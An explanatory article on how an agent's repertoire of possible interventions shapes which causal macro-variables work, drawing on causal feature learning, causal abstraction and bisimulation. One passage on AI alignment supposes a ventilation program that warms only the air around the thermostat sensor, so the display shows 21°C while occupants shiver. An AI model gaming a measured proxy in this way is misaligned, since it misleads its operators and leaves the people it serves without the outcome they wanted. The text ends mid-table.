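# How Differences in What AI Systems and Humans Can Manipulate Affect Their Causal Categories

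## What are causal macro-variables and intervention repertoires?

A causal macro-variable is a high-level quantity, such as temperature, blood pressure or price, that groups together many detailed states of a system. It counts as a cause because changing it reliably changes something else. An intervention repertoire is the set of changes that an agent can make to the world, with its own body or with tools. How useful a macro-variable is to an agent depends partly on that agent's intervention repertoire. Humans have similar bodies and therefore similar basic abilities to act. AI systems don't necessarily share those abilities, so they might settle on different variables. These ideas come from causal modelling, a field between statistics, computer science and philosophy.

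### A room full of air

A microstate is a complete description of a system at the finest level under consideration. That level may be molecules for a physicist and single purchases for an economist. A living room holds roughly 10²⁷ molecules of air, and its microstate at the molecular level would give the position and velocity of every one of them at some moment. But a thermostat reading of 21°C is enough to decide whether to put on a jumper.

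A vast number of microstates, differing in where each molecule is and how fast it moves, would produce the same thermostat reading of 21. These microstates form one group, and those that produce a reading of 22 form another. A macro-variable sorts microstates into groups and records only the group. The division is a partition, meaning that every microstate belongs to exactly one group. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, describes many scientific variables in this way. Temperature is a single number, the mean kinetic energy of all the particles. El Niño is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for every map of Pacific sea surface temperatures in which one specified region is more than 0.5°C warmer than normal.

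Whether temperature is a better way to partition the room's microstates than any other depends on the effect variable, the outcome whose changes someone wants to explain or control. One could also sort the microstates by whether the left half of the room contains an even number of molecules, which is a valid partition but not a useful one. CFL's *What is Causal Feature Learning?*, the guide to a program that builds macro-variables from raw data, uses the room as an example and takes the effect to be whether the air conditioner switches on. Any two particle configurations with the same temperature affect the air conditioner in the same way, so the remaining detail can be ignored for that purpose. If the effect were whether a smoke alarm goes off, temperature would be the wrong variable, because smoky and clear rooms can have the same temperature.

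Chalupka concludes from cases like this that there is no single true taxonomy of variables and that macro-variables are specific to a task. The human visual system tracks faces and objects, whereas brightness, edges and motion might matter far more to an insect. Pacific wind patterns grouped by their effect on sea temperature would probably fall into different classes if grouped by their effect on average income in the United States. His argument concerns effects and goals. What a creature can change is a separate consideration that requires the notion of an intervention.

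### Seeing a value and setting it

An intervention is a change from outside that sets or alters some part of a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) adds that an intervention on one particular variable must override whatever normally fixes that variable and must not change the processes that govern the others.

Someone who walks into the room and reads 27°C on the wall can infer that the sun has probably been out, or that the room has been full of people. Someone who has just forced the room to 27°C with a heater can infer neither. The temperature is the same in both cases, but the heater has cut the usual link between the weather and the room. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines a mathematical operator for the second case, written do(x). It deletes from a model the function that normally determines the variable X, puts the constant value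 x in its place and keeps the rest of the model unchanged. In general,

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) ≠ P(Y = y | X = x)

The left side is the probability of the outcome y after someone sets X to x, and the right side is its probability after someone observes that X is x.

The same encyclopedia entry gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines. An observer should still put the chance of a migraine at about 65% after seeing her eat a banana and about 12% after seeing her go without one, because eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency. If Cheryl instead decides whether to eat one regardless of whether she has the deficiency, the chance is 26% either way.

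Two quantities that look interchangeable to an observer can differ once someone intervenes. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) uses the example of how much today's outdoor temperature influences tomorrow's. The influence is negligible if "temperature" means that of the small volume of air around the sensor, but large if it means the average over the whole region. Observers don't have to choose between these meanings because the two temperatures largely coincide without intervention. They no longer coincide when someone intervenes, so "intervening on the temperature" is ill-defined. The thermostat has the same problem, since a match under its sensor raises the reading but leaves the room cold.

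Setting a macro-variable also differs from setting a microstate. As *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) explains, the exact firing times of all the neurons in a population determine whether it shows a 30 Hz rhythm, but an intervention that produces the rhythm may not fix when each neuron fires. Likewise, a heater that brings a room to 21°C puts it in one of the microstates in the 21°C group, without anyone choosing which one. This is harmless for most purposes, but Chalupka gives total cholesterol, the sum of two components called LDL and HDL, as an example where it causes problems. Suppose that LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. A "low-cholesterol diet" might then lower either component or both, with very different consequences for the heart, so experiments that adjust only the total can give inconsistent results.

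### Intervention repertoires

*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an online essay on causal modelling and AI alignment, draws a test from the cholesterol case. A variable is a good choice if its effect is consistent across all the different ways of implementing it at the low level. But agents may differ in which of those ways are available to them. If people could change cholesterol only with a drug that lowers LDL and never affects HDL, total cholesterol would be an adequate variable for managing heart disease. It would no longer be adequate once they acquired a second drug that lowered HDL.

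An agent's intervention repertoire is the set of interventions it can carry out, including those it makes with tools. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) use a similar restriction on interventions in their account of macro-variables. They argue that clustering low-level variables into a macro-variable makes sense only if the variables "work the same way" under the allowable interventions. Formal rules for grouping can make this condition exact.

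Writing down a repertoire is harder than it looks, because an action in the world is different from an intervention in a model. "Set the temperature to 18°C" is an operation on a model, whereas opening a window is an action that also changes the humidity and lets in noise from the street. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, separate the two by describing a system as a set of actions, one of which amounts to just watching, together with the probabilities of all the low-level features under each action. Variables like temperature are then defined as functions of those features. An agent's repertoire can naturally serve as the set of actions, so two agents in the same room correspond to two sets of actions over the same air.

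Jørgensen and colleagues use a dialogue to show why the separation is needed. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B always 5, but A also becomes always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and tells him to keep trying until the result matches her prediction. Her rule for what counts as an intervention on B comes from the model being tested. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, every model that fits the passive observations also counts as correct about interventions, so no experiment can refute such a model.

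Something other than the model therefore has to determine which actions count as interventions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia start from the actions. They declare certain actions elementary, stipulate that each changes the mechanism behind only one variable, and derive the direction of causation from that. They have in mind quantities such as gross national product, which many policies affect, but where it is quite unclear which of those policies would count as interventions on it. They offer the proposal tentatively, and its drawback is that causal structure in such domains then depends partly on which actions one calls elementary.

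Causation in general need not depend on what anyone can do. Philosophers who tied the concept of a cause closely to human agency faced the old objection that the Moon causes the tides even though nobody can move the Moon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a now common solution, which is to define an intervention as a causal process with certain features, whether or not a human being is behind it. An agent's repertoire is the subset of these possible interventions that the agent can actually perform. People have a concept of the Moon's pull even though nobody can manipulate it, which suggests that powers of action cannot fully explain human concepts.

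"What humans can do" can mean either their bodily repertoire or the larger repertoire they have with instruments and institutions. The bodily repertoire covers what a person can do unaided, such as pushing, carrying, speaking or shutting a window. Instruments and institutions add actions ranging from switching on an air conditioner to raising a central bank's interest rates. The larger repertoire contains everything in the bodily one, and only the larger one has grown much in recorded history.

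An AI system's repertoire is whatever it can change, which depends on what people connect it to. A chatbot without tools can only produce text. A program that runs a building's ventilation may be able to adjust forty vents every second but be unable to pick up a chair. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a setup where a language model proposes experiments and a human scientist carries them out and reports back, so the model acts through the scientist.

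The boundary between an AI system's repertoire and that of people with instruments is blurry. An AI system is itself an instrument, so in a broad sense people can do whatever their AI systems can do. That sense is too broad when the system chooses the actions itself and no person could have specified them one by one. Whether a given system's repertoire contains the human one, falls inside it or only overlaps with it is a factual question, and often an open one.

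### Refinement and cross-cutting

If two agents partition the same microstates differently, how their partitions differ matters a great deal. For example, four wooden pieces (a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square) can be partitioned in fifteen ways, three of which matter here.

| Sorting rule | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| By colour | red circle and red square; blue circle and blue square |
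| By shape | red circle and blue circle; red square and blue square |
| By colour and shape | each piece in a group of its own |

One partition refines another if it only splits the other's groups, so each old group is a union of new ones. Sorting by colour and shape together refines sorting by colour, because merging the red circle with the red square gives back the red group. It refines sorting by shape for the same reason. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape cross-cut, meaning neither refines the other, because red pieces can differ in shape and round pieces can differ in colour.

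The difference matters when predicting an effect, such as whether a piece fits through a round hole just wide enough for the circles. Someone who sorts by colour and shape can predict this by ignoring colour, but someone who sorts by colour alone cannot. Similarly, if an AI system's categories refine the human ones, merging them recovers the human categories in principle, though there may be far too many to merge in practice. If the two sets of categories cross-cut, at least one human category cannot be recovered by merging the AI system's categories.

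### Two questions about humans and AI systems

Whether shared powers of action explain why humans have the concepts they have is related to whether a wider range of interventions predicts categories that depart from human ones, but answering one question does not settle the other. Human concepts might depend heavily on what human hands can do and still be useful to a more capable agent. They might instead come mostly from perception and language, and new powers of action could still make them inadequate.

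Both questions arise in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because people state goals in human categories. "Keep the patients healthy" depends on grouping bodily states into healthy and unhealthy, and an AI system may not reason with those groups. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* points to a similar gap in technical work. An algorithm for detecting agents inside a larger system must be given convenient high-level variables to intervene on, but an actual training run provides only an enormous graph of low-level computations. Alignment researchers call a harder version of the problem an ontological crisis, in which the categories used to state a goal no longer apply at all.

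Discussions of AI systems with alien concepts tend to conflate three situations, which a ventilation program can illustrate. Suppose its operators want the people in the building to be comfortable and judge their comfort by the thermostat.

Besides temperature, the program might track an extra variable that the occupants have no word for, such as how the air is layered between floor and ceiling. The human category of temperature would remain intact, and an engineer could learn the new one.

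The program might also lack a human concept. Perhaps it groups the building's states only by what the next minute of electricity will cost, and no combination of those groups matches "the occupants are comfortable". The program would then have no category corresponding to an instruction about comfort. This could go unnoticed for a long time if the cheap states happened to be the comfortable ones.

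Human concepts might also stop predicting outcomes once the program acts. For example, if the program can warm only the air immediately around the sensor, the display could show 21°C while people shiver. The thermostat reading was a good guide to comfort in all the states that ordinary heating produced, but the program has produced a state outside that range. It could do this even if its only concept of temperature were the ordinary human one.

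These situations call for different evidence. Finding an unfamiliar variable inside a system suggests that the system has extra concepts, but does not show whether it lacks any human ones. Demonstrating that the system represents comfort would show that it has the concept, but would not assure the operators that their thermostat will keep tracking comfort when the system starts using vents in a way nobody had before.

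## How do the available interventions decide which variables work?

### Grouping microstates by their effects

One way to build a macro-variable is to ask, for each microstate, what would happen if someone brought it about. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed this idea for images. A microstate is then a complete pattern of black and white pixels, and the effect variable T is some yes-or-no behaviour of whoever or whatever is looking at the image. Two images i and j belong to the same group if

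P(T | do(i)) = P(T | do(j))

so that showing i and showing j make the behaviour equally likely. These groups form the causal partition of the images, and the macro-variable that records an image's group is the cause of T. The name for finding such variables in raw data is causal feature learning.

Their main example has two hidden coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar at a random position. If the second lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour becomes more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar, and when the first coin lands heads, whatever the image looks like. A vertical bar therefore predicts the behaviour without causing it, much as a barometer predicts the weather.

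| Image contains | Probability of the behaviour when the image arises naturally | Probability when someone makes the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical bar only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal bar only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

Drawing an image does not affect the first coin, which still lands heads half the time. A drawn image with a horizontal bar therefore produces the behaviour with probability ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1 = 5/6, whether or not it also has a vertical bar. Sorting the images by what an observer should predict gives four groups, the observational partition, while sorting them by what happens when someone makes them gives only two, "horizontal bar" and "no horizontal bar".

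Here the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, meaning that it only merges the observational groups. The Causal Coarsening Theorem of Chalupka and colleagues covers models in which the image and the hidden variables take discrete values, the behaviour comes after the image, and nothing in the image depicts the behaviour. Hidden variables may influence both the image and the behaviour. According to the theorem, among all such models that yield a given observational partition, almost all yield a causal partition that coarsens it.

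"Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero. For example, an exception would arise if heads on the first coin and a horizontal bar each added exactly 1/2 to the probability of the behaviour. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would then both accompany the behaviour half the time, so an observer would group them together. But drawing an image with only a vertical bar would produce the behaviour with probability 1/4, while drawing one with only a horizontal bar would produce it with probability 3/4.

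The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed, because an experimenter can test one image from each observational group, instead of every image, and merge the groups whose representatives have the same effect. Chalupka and colleagues trained a neural network on labels obtained in this way and used it to alter images to switch the behaviour on or off. At first almost 40% of the alterations failed. The team tested the altered images, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. After twenty rounds, only about 6% failed. The network presumably did badly at first because it had been trained on naturally occurring images, and the altered ones were unlike them.

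*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* extends the definition to cases where nobody has chosen the effect variable in advance. In its simulation, an experimenter shows images to a population of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar makes some of the neurons fire in a single joint pulse, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The images fall into four groups according to which bars they contain, and this is the coarsest partition that keeps all the information about how the images affect the neurons.

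Someone interested only in the pulse can use a coarser variable, as long as it has a definite effect on the pulse. "Contains a horizontal bar" does, but "contains a vertical bar" doesn't, because an image with a vertical bar produces the pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar and never if it has none. "Contains a vertical bar" does have a definite effect on the rhythm.

All of this assumes that the experimenter can produce any image. Chalupka and colleagues say that their notion of a cause depends on the ability to manipulate the image, and they expect physical constraints to restrict interventions much more in other fields. Because the definition compares all microstates, it does not depend on who is acting, so two agents that care about the same effect get the same partition however different their bodies and tools are. Differences in what agents can manipulate can affect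 their partitions only if there are some microstates that an agent cannot produce.

### When only some interventions are allowed

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) makes the set of allowed interventions part of the causal model. In its example, a room has two light bulbs and a window. Someone who cannot reach the switch and has no curtains to draw can take out either bulb or both. The model of the room therefore allows four interventions: do nothing, force the first bulb off, force the second off, or force both off. The model does not allow forcing a bulb on, although its equations determine what would happen if someone did.

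They then define what it takes for a macro-model to agree with a detailed model of the same system. One function, τ, summarises each microstate as a macrostate. A second function, ω, matches each allowed intervention on the details with an intervention in the macro-model. The requirement is

τ(P under do(i)) = Q under do(ω(i)), for every allowed intervention i

where P is the distribution of outcomes in the detailed model and Q the distribution in the macro-model. In words, carrying out i in full detail and then summarising the result must give the same answer as carrying out the matching intervention in the macro-model. If two allowed interventions match the same macro-intervention, the right-hand side is the same for both, so their summarised effects must be the same as well. This is consistency: every permitted way of setting a macro-variable to a value has the same effect.

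Two further conditions apply. First, every intervention in the macro-model must match at least one allowed intervention on the details, so that the macro-model contains only actions that someone can implement. Second, if one intervention on the details can follow another without undoing it, the same must hold for their counterparts in the macro-model.

A macro-variable must meet the requirement for every allowed intervention, so allowing more interventions can disqualify a macro-variable that works but cannot make a failing one work. The interventions that caused the failure are still in the larger set. This assumes that the macro-model contains only interventions that the agent can implement. If the macro-interventions had instead been specified beforehand, including some the agent could not implement, a new tool might supply a missing implementation and make the model pass. The tool would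 then have filled a gap in the agent's abilities without removing any inconsistency.

Averages are a useful test case because many human categories are averages or totals. Rubenstein and colleagues consider several causes that each feed into several effects by simple addition. If each cause has the same total influence, it doesn't matter which one supplies an increase, so the average of the causes is a consistent cause of the average of the effects. The proof also requires that an agent acting on the causes set all of them at once. If the agent sets only one, the others can still vary, so the average isn't fixed. Rubenstein and colleagues add that none of the macro-models they construct would remain exact if they allowed larger sets of interventions.

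Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* describes an election in which 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds in the same way to two campaign advertisements. A political scientist can replace the 99 votes with three group totals as long as the only possible interventions are to run or withhold the advertisements. If someone could also set one person's vote, that action would have no clear counterpart in the model of group totals.

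Beckers and Halpern's other example is from physics. The detailed description of an object gives its mass, speed and height, and the macro-description gives only its kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared) and its potential energy. They show that the macro-description works if the allowed interventions set mass, speed and height together, but fails if someone can set the mass alone, because the energies don't determine what setting the mass will do. For example, an object with a kinetic energy of 0.5 joules might have a mass of 1 kg and a speed of 1 metre per second, or a mass of 4 kg and a speed of 0.5 metres per second. Setting the mass to 2 kg raises the kinetic energy to 1 joule in the first case and lowers it to 0.25 joules in the second.

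So a more capable agent faces a stricter test, and for a weak agent the test can be so lax that passing it means very little. In an extreme case from Beckers and Halpern, the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and the surrounding conditions never vary. Two unrelated models then count as exact macro-models of each other under the definition of Rubenstein and colleagues.

Consistency also leaves many choices of variables open for agents with more interventions available. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a case where a single variable with four possible values can be treated as two yes-or-no variables and still pass the test, so the test doesn't even determine how many variables there are. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among the macro-models that pass. An agent's available interventions can therefore rule out some variables, but its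 choice among the rest must depend on something else, such as its goals or its memory.

The phrase "allowed interventions" is also ambiguous in a way that matters for comparing humans with AI systems. Beckers and Halpern suggest that the set might consist of interventions under our control, in which case the variables have to fit what we can do. But in their stricter definitions, the function that summarises microstates determines which interventions have a macro-level counterpart. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern describe the allowed sets as a way to keep only the interventions that can be abstracted, so the choice of variables restricts the interventions. That is reasonable for a scientist who is free to set awkward interventions aside, but it doesn't help someone whose categories have to keep working whatever another agent does.

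### Two averages and two opposite conclusions

An inconsistent macro-variable does not always look inconsistent to the agent using it. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give an example with four quantities. X₁ causes Y₁, and Y₂ causes X₂, with the simplest possible equations:

Y₁ = X₁ and X₂ = Y₂

Observers record only the two averages, X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2. For example, let X be advertising spending and Y be sales in two towns, measured in the same units. In the first town, advertising determines sales. In the second, the manager spends on advertising exactly what the shop takes in sales. Head office sees only the averages, which are equal as long as nobody intervenes.

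Suppose someone wants to raise average advertising by Δ. The changes in the two towns' budgets must add up to 2Δ, so any pair (2Δ + c, −c) will do. Only the first town's change affects sales, so average sales change by half of it, Δ + c/2. Since c can be any number, the effect of raising average advertising by Δ can be too. If the whole increase goes to the first town (c = 0), average sales rise by Δ. If it all goes to the second (c = −2Δ), average sales don't change. If the first town's budget falls by 2Δ and the second's rises by 4Δ (c = −4Δ), average sales fall by Δ.

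An agent that can act in only one town never encounters this ambiguity.

| Action | Change in X̄ | Change in Ȳ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise X₁ by 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise Y₁ by 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Raise X₂ by 2 | +1 | 0 |
| Raise Y₂ by 2 | +1 | +1 |

An agent able to move X₁ and Y₁ finds that raising average advertising (X̄) raises average sales (Ȳ), but raising average sales by other means does not change average advertising. It concludes that X̄ drives Ȳ. An agent able to move X₂ and Y₂ performs the same two kinds of experiment and concludes that Ȳ drives X̄. Each conclusion correctly predicts the results of every intervention available to the agent that drew it. Both agents use the same pair of variables, so comparing their vocabularies would not reveal the difference.

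An agent with all four actions can raise X̄ by 1 in two ways that have different effects on Ȳ, so for that agent neither average is a consistent cause of the other. It does better to model each town separately. It would then find that the causal facts about individual towns are the same for every agent, and that only those about the averages depend on who is acting.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia rely on this kind of dependence when they propose deriving the direction of causation from elementary actions. For two variables, X causes Y if the elementary actions are of only two types: those that change X but preserve the relation between X and Y, and those that preserve X but change the relation. The first agent's actions fit this definition with X̄ as the cause, because moving X₁ keeps the two averages equal and moving Y₁ changes only Ȳ.

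The definition can give odd results. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe an urn of red and blue balls with four permitted moves: replace a red ball with a blue one, replace a blue ball with a red one, add a red ball, or remove a red ball. The replacements keep the total number of balls the same, and adding or removing a red ball doesn't change the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the balls stood for molecules in a reaction that turns red into blue, the product would be the cause and the raw material the effect, which Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit is surprising.

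The dependence on actions matters even to readers who don't accept the definition, because it also arises in ordinary policy questions. One of their examples is reducing the traffic on a road. A strict speed limit sends some drivers onto other roads, which become busier, while better public transport can reduce traffic without doing this. The effect of reducing traffic on the road therefore has no single value unless we specify how the traffic is reduced.

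### Aggregates and the usual mix of microstates

*Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2023) shows that a total whose components have unequal effects can still have a well-defined effect, provided that interventions on it satisfy a certain condition. The paper treats such totals as the normal case, and total cholesterol is a familiar example. If consistency were required, most of the totals and averages in economics and medicine would be useless as causes.

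The condition concerns the mix of microstates. A shop might sell pencils at £1 and pens at £3, with an owner who records only the number of items sold and the revenue. Ten items could bring in anything from £10 to £30, depending on the combination of pencils and pens, which is the microstate. Setting the number of items to ten doesn't specify that combination, so Zhu and colleagues add a probability distribution over the microstates that have ten items. The distribution might make ten pencils certain or spread the probability over several combinations.

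They call a macro-intervention natural if this distribution is the one that already holds among undisturbed cases with the same total. Suppose that days with ten sales have usually had five of each item. Staying open for longer may well bring in more customers of the usual kind, and if so the owner can read the result off the old records: ten sales will mean about £20. More formally, let x be the detailed list of sales, x̄ the total and ȳ the revenue. If nothing hidden influences both the individual sales and the revenue, then under a natural intervention

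P(ȳ | do(x̄)) = Σₓ P(ȳ | x) P(x | x̄) = P(ȳ | x̄)

The sum runs over all lists x with total x̄, and P(x | x̄) is the usual mix of those lists. Because the intervention doesn't change this mix, forcing the total has the same effect as observing it, and the owner doesn't need to know the price of anything.

A promotion that sells only pencils replaces that factor with a different one, so ten sales now bring in £10 instead of the £20 predicted from the records. Statisticians normally take such a gap between intervening and observing as a sign of confounding by a hidden common cause, but no such cause exists here. This is an example of the paradoxical confounding in the paper's title. Zhu and colleagues show that the choice of microstates can create confounding between totals when the detailed variables have none, and can also remove it.

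Old records of a total, such as daily sales, reflect the mix of components that past conditions produced, including any interventions people were already making. A new kind of intervention played no part in forming that mix, so it need not change the components in the old proportions, and there is some reason to expect that it won't. An agent told to reach ten sales a day will look for the easiest way to do it, and if pencils are easiest to sell, it will sell pencils. The more precisely an agent can choose among combinations of components with the same total, the less reason there is to expect its choices to resemble the usual mix.

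A macro-variable can be useful either because every way of setting it has the same effect or because the ways have different effects but occur in stable proportions. The first condition, consistency, fails if an agent's repertoire contains two ways with different effects, even if the agent never uses one of them. The proportions, however, depend on what agents actually do. A human category that relies on stable proportions could therefore work well for a long time and then fail because someone started to act differently, even if what is physically possible has not changed.

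Zhu and colleagues argue that it is impractical to use only unambiguous aggregates, and that causal claims about aggregates usually have a definite meaning only with reference to the microstates. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had proposed measuring how far a macro-model departs from exactness, but this requires weighting each detailed intervention, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that people could agree on the weights. An agent's own habits of action would be an obvious source for them, but two agents with different habits would then disagree about how good the same macro-variable is.

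### Actions as transformations of states

The accounts so far start with a causal model and add a list of interventions. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, instead starts with an agent that can act and asks when its simplified picture of the world is accurate. In his framework, an action maps each possible state of the world to the state that results. The action might be a robot's whole routine, such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. After the action, some process runs without further interference and produces an outcome.

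His example is a robot arm with a camera and a set of dominoes. The robot can place a domino, remove one, put up a barrier or choose which domino to push. The process is to push the chosen domino and wait until everything stops falling. The exact physical state of the dominoes contains far more detail than the robot needs, so the robot uses a summary.

Cohen's condition for an accurate summary is that a certain diagram commutes. It can be drawn as a square, with the real state before an action at the top left, the real state after it at the top right, and the summary of each below it. One route from the top left to the bottom right is to act in the real world and then summarise the result. The other is to summarise first and then apply the model's version of the action to the summary. The diagram commutes if both routes always end in the same place, for every action the agent has. A second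 square represents the same requirement for the process. Summarising the state and then predicting the outcome must give the same result as letting the dominoes fall and then summarising what happened.

Suppose the summary lists only which positions in a row have a domino. For a robot that always places dominoes at a fixed spacing, this list is enough to predict which dominoes will fall. Removing the third domino and then making the list also gives the same result as crossing the third entry off the old list. A robot that can also slide dominoes a few centimetres could make two rows with the same list, one in which every domino can reach its neighbour and one with a gap that is too wide. The list is then not enough to predict which dominoes will fall, so this robot needs to include distances in its summary.

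The square gives a different result for the two averages than the earlier tests did. If the system starts undisturbed, each of the four actions in the table passes by itself, because X̄ and Ȳ are enough to work out the new values. That includes raising X₁ and raising X₂, the pair that made "raise X̄" ambiguous. Cohen's model has a separate entry for each real action, so it can represent these as different actions with different results. A problem arises only when both are given the same name. An agent that gains new powers might therefore keep its old categories for states and distinguish more finely between actions instead.

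An agent that summarizes the state by the average of X₁ and X₂ can't always keep that summary when it gains a new action. If the action sets X₁ to 5, it raises the average from 3 to 4.5 when X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 4, but from 3 to 3.5 when X₁ = 4 and X₂ = 2. No prediction from the average alone could be right in both cases, so the agent has to change its summary.

Actions also determine what counts as a mechanism in this framework. A mechanism is a rule for predicting one variable from others that stays valid under many different actions. For example, when two dominoes stand one behind the other, the second falls whenever the first falls onto it. This rule still holds after the robot removes dominoes elsewhere in the row, but not after it puts a barrier between the two. As with consistency, more actions mean more ways for a rule to fail. Cohen calls an action surgical if it invalidates exactly one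 mechanism and replaces it with a new one.

The paper is a theoretical sketch without experiments. A model can contain actions that the agent can't perform, such as removing the Moon. Cohen says it isn't clear which of these virtual actions a model should admit, though he suggests that only physically possible ones may be of interest. The answer affects how much we can learn from the theory about human concepts. If an agent's summary had to commute with every physically possible action, its own repertoire would hardly matter, and two agents interested in the same outcomes would face the same constraints whatever their bodies could do. That is close to the original assumption of causal feature learning, where an experimenter can produce any image. Differences in repertoire affect an agent's variables only to the extent that the agent builds them around what it can do, rather than around every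 action it can imagine.

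## Does a wider repertoire refine human categories or cut across them?

If an AI system can do everything people can do and more, its categories might refine the human ones or cut across them. A world of three bits is small enough that we can work out when each happens.

### Three bits and two swaps

The microstate of this world consists of three bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and all eight microstates from 000 to 111 are equally likely. The effect variable is a lamp that is on when x₁ is 1. The example is invented, and the results about it follow from the definitions rather than from any published paper.

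An agent that can only watch the lamp needs two groups of microstates, "on" and "off". Suppose it gains an action that swaps bits 1 and 2. The lamp is off in both 000 and 010, but the swap leaves it off in 000 and turns it on in 010. To predict what its actions will do, the agent now has to tell these two microstates apart. In general, two microstates belong to the same group if no sequence of the agent's actions, including the empty sequence in which it does nothing, leads from them to different effects.

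| Available actions | Bits that can reach the first position | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ | 2 |
| Swap bits 1 and 2 | x₁, x₂ | 4 |
| Swap bits 1 and 3 | x₁, x₃ | 4 |
| Both swaps | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 8 |

The two partitions with four groups cut across each other. An agent with only the 1–2 swap groups 000 with 001 but not with 010, while an agent with only the 1–3 swap groups 000 with 010 but not with 001. An agent with both swaps separates all eight microstates and can recover either four-group partition by ignoring one bit. So if people had only the 1–2 swap and an AI system had both, the system's categories would refine the human ones.

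Causal feature learning sorts microstates by the effect of bringing each one about, so it would give every agent in the table the same two groups. Grouping by sequences of actions sorts microstates by what an agent could still do from each one, so the groups depend on the agent's repertoire.

### More actions mean more tests

Let A be a repertoire and B a larger one that contains it. The general result takes two lines to prove:

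1. If two microstates share a group under B, no sequence of B's actions leads from them to different effects.
2. Every sequence of A's actions is also a sequence of B's actions, so the two microstates share a group under A as well.

Each sequence of actions is a test that can separate two microstates, and adding tests never merges microstates already separated. Every B group therefore lies inside an A group, so B's partition refines A's.

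The resulting groups also satisfy Cohen's condition for an accurate summary. If two microstates share a group, the states that follow from any single action also share a group, because that action and any test after it together form a longer test that was already used to define the groups. An agent can therefore update its summary without checking the microstate again.

The proof makes several assumptions that may be false of people and AI systems. It assumes that B contains every action in A, and that both agents care about the same effect, take into account every action they could take, separate microstates that differ even slightly in their effects, and have enough memory to store all the groups.

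### Bisimulation

Computer scientists have a version of this rule for worlds where actions have uncertain results. They describe such a world as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions, the reward for taking each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2004, credit Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) with comparing several notions of equivalence between states and choosing bisimulation as the most appropriate. A partition is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy

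r(s, a) = r(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a), for every action a and every group C

Two states can share a group only if each action yields the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading into each group. Many partitions can meet this condition, including the one that puts every state in its own group, but the useful one is the coarsest.

The condition refers to the groups it defines, so finding the coarsest partition takes several rounds. The procedure starts with all the states in one group and splits it wherever rewards differ. It then separates states within a group if some action has different chances of leading from them into the current groups, and repeats this until no more splits are needed. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapted the procedure from an earlier one for shrinking automata, which are simple abstract machines.

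If the agent with the 1–2 swap earns a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is on, the first round splits the microstates by x₁. The swap leads into the "on" group exactly when x₂ = 1, so the second round splits both groups by x₂. Neither the rewards nor the swap's chances of reaching the four new groups depend on x₃, so the process stops.

If repertoire B includes every action in repertoire A, any partition that meets the definition's condition for all actions in B also meets it for all actions in A. The coarsest such partition for A is therefore the same as the one for B or coarser.

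Bisimulation and the sequence test agree when nothing is random but can disagree otherwise. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with a single action and two starting states. Whether the later rewards will be 1s or 2s is settled by chance at the first step from one state, and one step later from the other. Both states produce the same sequences of rewards with the same probabilities, so the sequence test groups them together, but they aren't bisimilar. The difference would matter to an agent that could see the intermediate state and bet on the outcome. Bisimulation is therefore the safer definition for agents that respond to what they see.

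### An agent with two bits of memory

Now suppose an agent with both swaps can store only two bits about the current microstate. It later has to predict the lamp's state after doing nothing (probability 0.5), after the 1–2 swap (0.1) or after the 1–3 swap (0.4), and it doesn't know in advance which it will face. If it lacks the relevant bit, it guesses and is right half the time.

| Bits stored | Accuracy after no swap | After the 1–2 swap | After the 1–3 swap | Overall |
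|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| x₁ and x₃ | 100% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| x₂ and x₃ | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

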